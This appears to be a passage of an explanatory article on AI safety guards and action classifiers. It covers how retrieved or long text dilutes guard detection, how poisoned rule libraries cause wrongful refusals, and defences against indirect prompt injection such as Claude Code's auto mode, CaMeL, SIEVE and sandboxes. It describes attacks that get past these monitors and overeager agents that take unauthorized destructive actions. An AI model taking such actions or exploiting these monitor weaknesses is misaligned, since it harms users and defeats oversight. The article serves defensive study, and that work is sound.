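At the average flip rate, adding the passages changes the verdict on 109 of 1,000 harmful queries. If 72% of those flips are negative, the guard newly misses about 78 queries and newly catches about 31, so total misses rise by a little under 50.

The measured rise was larger, at 7.3 percentage points, or 73 queries per 1,000. The 72% average weights every guard equally, but Llama Guard 4 flipped most often, and about 90% of its flips were negative. With that guard alone, 240 verdicts would change, giving 216 new misses and 24 new catches. For the average guard, 109 flips and a net rise of 73 imply about 91 new misses and 18 new catches.

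For comparison, *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that one of the better-balanced ones missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. A rise of 7.3 points is therefore about three-quarters of a fairly good guard's miss rate, though the two studies used different prompts.

When a guard model misses a harmful query, the main model may still refuse to answer it. But She and colleagues cite An, Zhang and Dredze, who found that retrieved documents also make the main model more likely to produce unsafe text. The same documents can therefore weaken the guard and the main model at once.

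Each new miss resembles the deactivation of the car's filter, because the guard accepts something it would otherwise reject. The car's filter made that mistake only when given a false position, whereas the Wikipedia passages were genuine and irrelevant to whether the query was harmful. The study therefore shows that these guards' verdicts can change because of data that should not matter. It does not measure what an attacker could achieve by choosing or writing the documents, and its newest models date from 2025.

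### A push towards "safe"

A single passage caused most of the verdict flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more. But for some guards, the extra passages changed the direction of the flips. The share of Llama Guard 4's flips on queries that were negative rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten.

The relevance of the retrieved documents had a modest effect. When She and colleagues replaced the matching passages with random ones, three guards changed their verdicts on queries less often and two changed them more often. On answers, four of the five changed their verdicts slightly less often. Using a different search program also reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

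The researchers then repeated the test with 1,569 harmless queries that guards tend to flag by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips went from correct to wrong, so the passages reduced false alarms overall. Together with the extra misses on harmful queries, this suggests that encyclopedia text pushes input guards towards "safe" whether or not the query is harmful. The researchers propose that guards may associate informative prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the text becomes more complicated.

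They also tried two remedies:

- **More reasoning.** Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about half a percentage point on queries and 1.5 points on answers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b used up its allowance of text before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.
- **A warning in the prompt.** Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five on queries and for all five on answers. But on queries, it increased the share of negative flips for four of the five.

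Another option is to run the guard both with and without the documents and block the query if either verdict is "unsafe". In the average case above, the system would catch the 91 queries that the guard flags only without the documents, plus the 18 that it flags only with them. It would also keep the false alarms from both checks and double the number of guard runs. She et al. did not test this option.

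### Newer guards and longer texts

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard configurations, including several newer models. They placed short safe or unsafe texts inside Wikipedia passages that some of the same guards had already judged harmless, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of unsafe texts that the guards detected fell by about 50 percentage points from the shortest to the longest versions, while their recognition of safe texts barely changed.

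| Guard | Unsafe texts detected at 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | 88% | 85% | 33% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% | 78% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 0.1% |

The five passages in the 2025 study totaled at least 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, so the table's middle column is the closest match. At that length, most of the guards lost only a few points, but Llama Guard 4 lost more than half of its detections. Some newer guards therefore seem fairly steady with a handful of documents, but an agent that reads long files can easily exceed the length at which most of them fail. WildGuard's result at the longest setting looks especially bad partly because the researchers counted outputs that were not valid verdicts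 as errors, and WildGuard produced many of them.

To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers filled the whole space with copies of the unsafe text. Detection then fell by only 18 points, so the main cause was dilution, the shrinking share of unsafe text in what the guard read. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In six guards, attention on the unsafe text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the surrounding text grew. When the researchers hid the surrounding text from these guards, detection in the longer samples rose from 48% to 70%.

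The two studies differ on whether relevant or random text affects guards more. Chen, Wu and Hu found that guards usually missed more when the surrounding text was random than when it was on the same topic, while in the 2025 study relevant passages disturbed most guards more. The studies agree on some models. Llama Guard 4 did worse with random text in both. The one clear exception to Chen, Wu and Hu's finding was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and the other gpt-oss models were also steadier with random passages on queries in the 2025 study. The effect of relevance probably depends on the guard.

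Because dilution causes most of the loss, one remedy is to split a long text into pieces, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any piece is unsafe. A version that adjusts the size of the pieces to the length of the text raised the average score of six guards from 65 to 82, on a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

The method also raised the average detection rate for two published kinds of attack that use long prompts, from 74% to 100% for one and from 65% to 81% for the other. Both were designed to get past the main model's safety training, so the results don't show how well the method would work against someone trying to fool the guard. Checking pieces separately takes more computing time, and it could miss a harm that appears only when the pieces are read together.

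### Harms that only context reveals

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant says they are. The answer looks harmless on its own. A guard that also reads the retrieved leaflet can detect that the combination is dangerous, but one that reads only the question and answer has to rely on what it learned in training.

Guard models have the same difficulty with conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models to comply with requests they had first refused. The study warns that a message Llama Guard labels safe may still serve the harmful aim by referring to something said earlier. A guard that checks one message at a time can't interpret such a reference.

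In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, three of them built for the task, on 194 prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the new terms raised the judges' average score by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of about 10%, and let some smaller models compete with much larger ones. Explanations brought no consistent benefit on a second set of prompts, which used regional terms that most of the judges probably knew already.

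Irrelevant explanations did not notably lower the scores, unlike the irrelevant Wikipedia passages in the other two studies. One likely reason is that a one-sentence explanation dilutes a prompt much less than five Wikipedia passages do. If so, a developer could keep much of the benefit of context by giving the guard a short, specific piece of information instead of everything the search returned.

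Context also lowers false alarms, but this can happen for the same reason that guards miss more attacks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for robots and similar agents. Without a camera image of the surroundings, a guard called EMBGuard flagged 27% of harmless plans, perhaps because a bare list of actions sounds more dangerous than it is. Adding the image reduced this to 18%, and the agent completed more of its tasks. The study attributes the improvement to a weaker danger signal, which also let more attacks through.

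Whether a guard should read retrieved documents depends on the harm it is looking for. A guard looking for requests to write malware gains little from an encyclopedia article, because the request is harmful whatever the article says. A guard checking medical answers may need the drug's leaflet, and its developer then has to protect the leaflet as carefully as the guard. Documents from strangers may also contain prompt injections aimed at the guard, so some developers withhold all tool outputs from their classifiers.

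### Guards that look up rules and examples

Some guards search a library of written rules or labelled examples for entries that resemble the current request, instead of relying only on what they learned in training. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an evaluator that judges text against written policies and can adopt new ones without retraining. *PolicyMem* (2026) surveys several related designs, including one in which developers put labelled harmful documents into the database as tripwires.

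*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early guard of this kind, built by engineers at Meta. Before giving a verdict, the guard reads the two safe and two unsafe prompts in its library that are most similar to the one it is judging. Developers can update the library within minutes or hours, while retraining a guard usually takes days or weeks. On one unfamiliar test set, adding 1,691 relevant examples raised the guard's score from 0.23 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

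The library is also another source of data that the guard depends on. To test how closely the guard followed its examples, the Meta team swapped every label in the library, marking safe examples unsafe and unsafe examples safe. The guard then labelled more than 99% of safe prompts unsafe, but only 12% of unsafe prompts safe. The researchers attribute the difference to the underlying model's safety training, which had already taught it to recognize harmful content. Still, that 12% included 1,115 unsafe prompts that the guard had caught with the correct library.

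*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a less extreme, more realistic error than this complete swap, using a guard that adds to its library as it works. Each entry pairs the conditions for blocking a type of request with the conditions for allowing similar but harmless ones. A second check discards retrieved entries that don't apply. This guard wrongly refused 7% to 14% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 28% to 85% for earlier guards.

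The researchers then planted false entries in the library, simulating two attackers. One could influence the library only through the guard's normal learning process, while the other could write to it directly. The share of harmful requests that got through was 2.1% with a clean library and at most 2.5% after the attacks. Wrongful refusals increased much more, from 10.8% to as much as 32.1% when the attacker could write directly.

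In both studies, false entries mostly caused unnecessary blocking. This is less dangerous than letting harmful requests through, but it can make a service useless for some topics. An operator who faces constant false alarms may also switch the guard off, as airline crews have done with terrain warnings.

The limited effect of false permissions fits another result from Alloula and colleagues. When they changed the safety rules in the prompt, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts on one set of prompts, although the new rules required changes to more than 15%. The judges followed the changed rules more than twice as well when asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Safety training apparently makes the judges keep applying their original standard of safety. This gives some protection against false rules, but it also means that a guard may often ignore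 a legitimate rule that a company adds to its library.

Choi and colleagues found a simple defence against the false entries. When they gave unvetted entries a much lower weight in the search, the guard no longer retrieved the planted ones, and wrongful refusals returned to about the normal level. They did not test an attacker who also had the guard's instructions and wrote entries to exploit the conditions for allowing requests. The defence also requires a reliable record of who wrote each entry. It slows the quick updates that make a library attractive, because a genuine new rule would have little effect until someone approved it.

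## Should a safeguard read untrusted text at all?

A document cannot mislead a safeguard that never reads it. Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes programs, runs commands and uses the network on a user's computer. Claude Code used to ask for permission before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accepted 93% of the requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an action classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place.

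Claude Code's classifier doesn't check file reads, which change nothing, or edits inside the project folder, which users can review later. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations and all tool outputs, so the classifier never reads the files and web pages that the agent has read.

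### Judging an action without its cause

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and a file in the project contains a planted instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the classifier receives the user's request to fix a bug and the agent's command to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. The classifier can block the command without reading the file, because nothing in the user's request calls for sending passwords. The command would be just as wrong if the agent had issued it by mistake.

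The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

An agent about to do something harmful may give a persuasive reason for it, such as a claim that the user approved the action earlier. Anthropic removes these explanations so that they cannot mislead the classifier. The car's filter likewise checked the acceleration the autopilot requested without using the reason for the request.

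### The cost of not looking

Without the tool outputs, the classifier cannot determine where a detail came from. Anthropic gives the example of a job number on a shared computer cluster. If the user never mentioned the number, the agent may have looked it up or invented it, and the classifier receives the same command either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the outputs protects the classifier against text planted in them.

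The classifier is designed to block many of these uncertain actions. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode would block that deletion.

The agent can sometimes resolve the uncertainty by making the command more explicit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier blocks certain delete commands if they refer to a folder through a variable whose value it cannot find. The agent may then repeat the command with the folder's full name written out.

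This shows the classifier what the command will delete, but not whether the agent has chosen the right folder. A false statement in a document can therefore still cause harm through an action the user requested. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a supplier and a forged invoice supplies the account number, a classifier that reads only the request and the payment command has little basis for blocking the payment.

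### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second consisted of *overeager* actions, in which the agent tried to help but did something dangerous that the user had not authorized. The third contained artificial attempts to steal data.

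| | 10,000 real actions wrongly blocked | 52 real overeager actions missed | 1,000 synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but the number of missed data thefts rose from 18 to 57.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it may leave out subtler ones that nobody noticed.

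In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Removing documents from the classifier's input cannot prevent this error, because the misleading evidence is in the user's words.

### What happened when the classifier saw more

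Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, but the classifier then did worse on the overeager actions. The company suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's account less likely to influence the decision. Guard models also miss more harmful content when harmless text surrounds it.

When the user's messages were also removed, leaving only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic did not publish figures for either version.

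Later in 2026, giving a classifier more information did help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or contained unsaved changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

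The source of the information probably explains the difference. Claude Code checks for unsaved changes itself and reports the result to the classifier, so a sentence on a web page cannot change that result. The approval records in the network benchmark helped for the same reason.

The current classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Anyone who can edit that file can add text that the classifier will read, so the file's owner has to control who can edit it.

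### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless a user or organization has chosen otherwise. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps.

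Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people are poor at reviewing permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's latest figure.

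Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The result is weak evidence of how much the classifier helped, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even without auto mode. The attacks had also been tuned to an older model, Opus 4.7.

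In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (26 August 2026), the security researcher wunderwuzzi reported harmful chains of actions that got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### A separate screen for incoming text

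The agent still has to read outside text to do its work, even if the classifier does not. Planted text could lead the agent to propose an action that looks harmless to the classifier. Anthropic therefore scans each tool output with a separate detector, called a probe, before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the text the agent receives.

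The probe has to read untrusted text, but it cannot approve actions. If an attacker gets past it, the only effect is that the agent receives no warning. For the attack to succeed, the planted text must still get the agent to propose a harmful action, and the classifier, which does not see that text, must then accept the action.

Claude Code needs further checks when its main agent delegates work to another agent, called a subagent. The main agent writes the subagent's instructions, but they appear where the user's message normally would, so every task looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, because the subagent may have read hostile text while working. If the classifier finds a problem in this final review, it still delivers the subagent's report but adds a warning.

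### Detectors against attackers who adapt

A detector that works well on known attacks can still fail against an adaptive attack, which needs only one wording that gets through. Kang, Xiang and colleagues note in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) that detectors often generalize poorly and are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Detectors can also flag harmless instructions, such as a professor's email about how to submit homework.

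Kang and colleagues instead ask the model to list the instructions it is about to follow, then trace each one to its source. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the system alerts the user or removes the suspicious passage and tries again. On a set of web tasks, this method reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% for one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% for another.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a defence that slightly changes the model's internal calculations for every piece of tool output, to make the model less likely to treat that text as an instruction. It doesn't try to detect which outputs contain attacks. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Against the same attacker, the strongest filter that left the agent useful gave little more protection than no defence.

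CounterSteer was weaker when the attacker kept the action the same and changed only a detail, such as the recipient of a message the user had asked the agent to send. Russinovich concludes that preventing this requires checking where the details come from.

### Comparing defences for the agent

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making the agent itself more resistant to attack. The benchmark uses realistic computer tasks, such as fixing programs and organizing files, with instructions planted in the material the agent will read. The comparison of defences used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the attack success rates are much higher than in the full benchmark. The figures are averages over five models.

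| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Hardened instructions | Tells the agent repeatedly to follow only the user's task | 14.3% |
| Marked boundaries | Labels where outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Rewriting | Paraphrases outside text to remove commands | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Blocks text that a guard model judges malicious | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Does the same with another guard model | 44.0% |

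Hardened instructions reduced attacks the most, but their effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Marked boundaries helped all five models resist attacks but made Gemma complete fewer tasks.

Rewriting made two of the models slightly more vulnerable. The agent's own model did the rewriting, so it still had to process the hostile text. The guard models offered limited protection, probably because they were built to find harmful conversations, and a planted instruction to change a configuration file can look like ordinary technical work.

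Nguyen and colleagues did not run every defence on the same tasks, so small differences in the table mean little. The attacks also did not adapt to the defences. Hardened instructions might work less well against an attacker who knew about them. They might also work less well against plausible false claims, which were harder to stop with a prompt in the network benchmark.

Training models to resist injection worked better than results from prompting alone might suggest. In a separate test, 7.8% of attacks succeeded against a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, compared with 29.6% against the original model. The same training reduced the rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

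### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Monday's minutes to Anna. The system would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, but no documents.
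2. It writes a plan: find the minutes, look up Anna's address in the contacts and send the minutes to that address.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan. If it needs a detail from a document, a second model extracts it, but that model cannot call any tools.
4. The program records where each value came from. Before it sends the email, it checks that the address came from the contacts.

If the minutes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger, the plan still has no step for doing so, because text in the minutes can supply values but cannot add actions. Protection against SQL injection works in a similar way.

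Recording the source of each value is called *provenance tracking*. It lets the program tell whether the agent looked up an address or invented it, which auto mode's classifier cannot do. But a correct source can contain a false value. If someone has changed Anna's address in the contacts, the email goes to the wrong person even though every check succeeds.

A fixed plan also does not protect the content of an answer. Kang and colleagues give the example of an email summary that contains false information or a fraudulent link. The assistant still reads the email and writes a summary, so the attack does not change the plan or the route the data takes.

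### Security and usefulness

A strict plan can make an agent less useful, because many tasks require the agent to find out what to do along the way.

In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared four designs on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action often depends on what the agent finds in a document. IPIGuard fixes the order of tool calls in advance. DRIFT sets rules in advance but can accept changes during the task. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy passages support the details of each action. Their own design, also called SIEVE, combines a plan with a second check for doubtful cases.

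| Design | Successful attacks, out of 320 | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.1% | 100% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% |

IPIGuard stopped the most attacks but also prevented more than half of the ordinary tasks from being completed. SIEVE and DRIFT were almost equally secure, with 19 attacks succeeding against SIEVE and 21 against DRIFT, but SIEVE allowed more tasks to be completed.

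Stopping an attack did not always mean that the agent completed the user's task. When an attack was present, the agent completed 43.8% of tasks with SIEVE and 47.5% without any defence.

These designs also depend on tools with clearly separate functions. INFUSE agents could do everything through a command line, where the same program may serve both the user's task and an attack. For this setting, Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified control that reproduced only CaMeL's central rule, and adapted another system, Progent, which allows only actions needed for the task. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent greatly reduced task completion on three of the four models for which it was measured. Because the control was simplified, the test does not show how the full CaMeL system would perform.

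### Checking only the doubtful actions

SIEVE aims to be as secure as a plan without being as rigid. Before the agent starts, a model uses the user's request and the tool list to write out the expected steps and the expected source of each value. Some values come directly from the request, such as a payment of $50. Others must come from a particular field in an earlier tool output.

If a proposed action and all its values match the plan, SIEVE lets it run without consulting a model again. If the action departs from the plan, or SIEVE cannot determine a value in advance, a second model assesses whether the user's task requires the action. SIEVE combines this assessment with scores for the action's risk, the reliability of the source and its relevance to the request. It then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

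Checking only the doubtful actions required 43% fewer assessments than checking every action. The agent completed the same share of ordinary tasks.

The second model needs the task history, including what the agent has read, and also receives the agent's reason for the action. This information lets it recognize a legitimate change of plan, but also exposes it to the text and explanations that auto mode hides from its classifier. Liang and colleagues tested this weakness by letting an attacker model, given SIEVE's scoring rules, rewrite each planted text once. The attack success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. An attacker who could make many attempts might do better.

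### When the document contains the task

Liang and colleagues examined all 19 attacks that succeeded against SIEVE in the main test and found the same cause in each. The user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced that description.

In one case, the user told the agent to complete the action item in a calendar event. The attacker had changed that item to sharing a budget file with an outsider. The agent was following the user's request, and there was no copy of the original event to compare against. Even the user might not have known which version was genuine.

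For the agent, this is like a false reading from the only available sensor. Reading the event more closely would not settle the question, because the false version could be entirely plausible. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system needs independent evidence, such as an authenticated copy of the event.

Kang and colleagues argue that users should explicitly mark the text whose instructions they want the agent to follow. A mark helps only if the marked text is genuine. Russinovich excludes tasks that require following instructions in such text from CounterSteer's scope and leaves them to systems that track who has the authority to give instructions.

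### Limits that do not depend on reading

A *sandbox* restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It does not need to interpret a document or work out what the user wanted, so persuasive text has no effect on its rules.

Anthropic uses sandboxes alongside its classifiers. Its *How we contain Claude across products* explains that better safeguards make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. A sandbox limits that damage. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them.

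But an agent often needs some access to the outside world, and an attacker may be able to misuse that access. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts and along permitted routes out of the sandbox. The earlier theft of private data through an approved address shows that a list of permitted destinations is not enough. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone has to configure access for each new capability.

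Claude Code can combine a sandbox with auto mode. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. If a command needs access, the agent must name the addresses, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Approval opens only those addresses, and only for that command.

### What each design still trusts

| Safeguard | Untrusted text it reads | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
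| Auto mode's classifier | No tool outputs | The user's messages, CLAUDE.md and facts that Claude Code checks |
| CaMeL's planning model | None | The user's message and the tool list |
| SIEVE | Some, when it assesses doubtful actions | The user's message, the tool list and sources the user tells the agent to follow |
| Sandbox | None | The list of permitted files and addresses |

People copy emails, error messages and web pages into their requests, so a user's message can contain text the user didn't write. If a pasted email contains a planted instruction, a system that trusts the whole message may treat the instruction as the user's. Separating the user's words from pasted text would help, but the user would have to mark which text was pasted.

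Tool descriptions can be false too. CaMeL and SIEVE plan from these descriptions, and many agents use tools from outside suppliers. If a description is false, the planner may choose the tool for a harmless purpose and get a harmful result. Liang and colleagues assume the descriptions are trustworthy, and Russinovich assumes an attacker cannot change them.

Missing information can also cause a safeguard to fail. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish any changes, auto mode's classifier blocks attempts to publish them. But the classifier rereads this instruction from the conversation at each check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the instruction is lost, the classifier stops enforcing it. For a firm limit, Anthropic advises users to set a deny rule, which Claude Code stores separately and enforces without the classifier.
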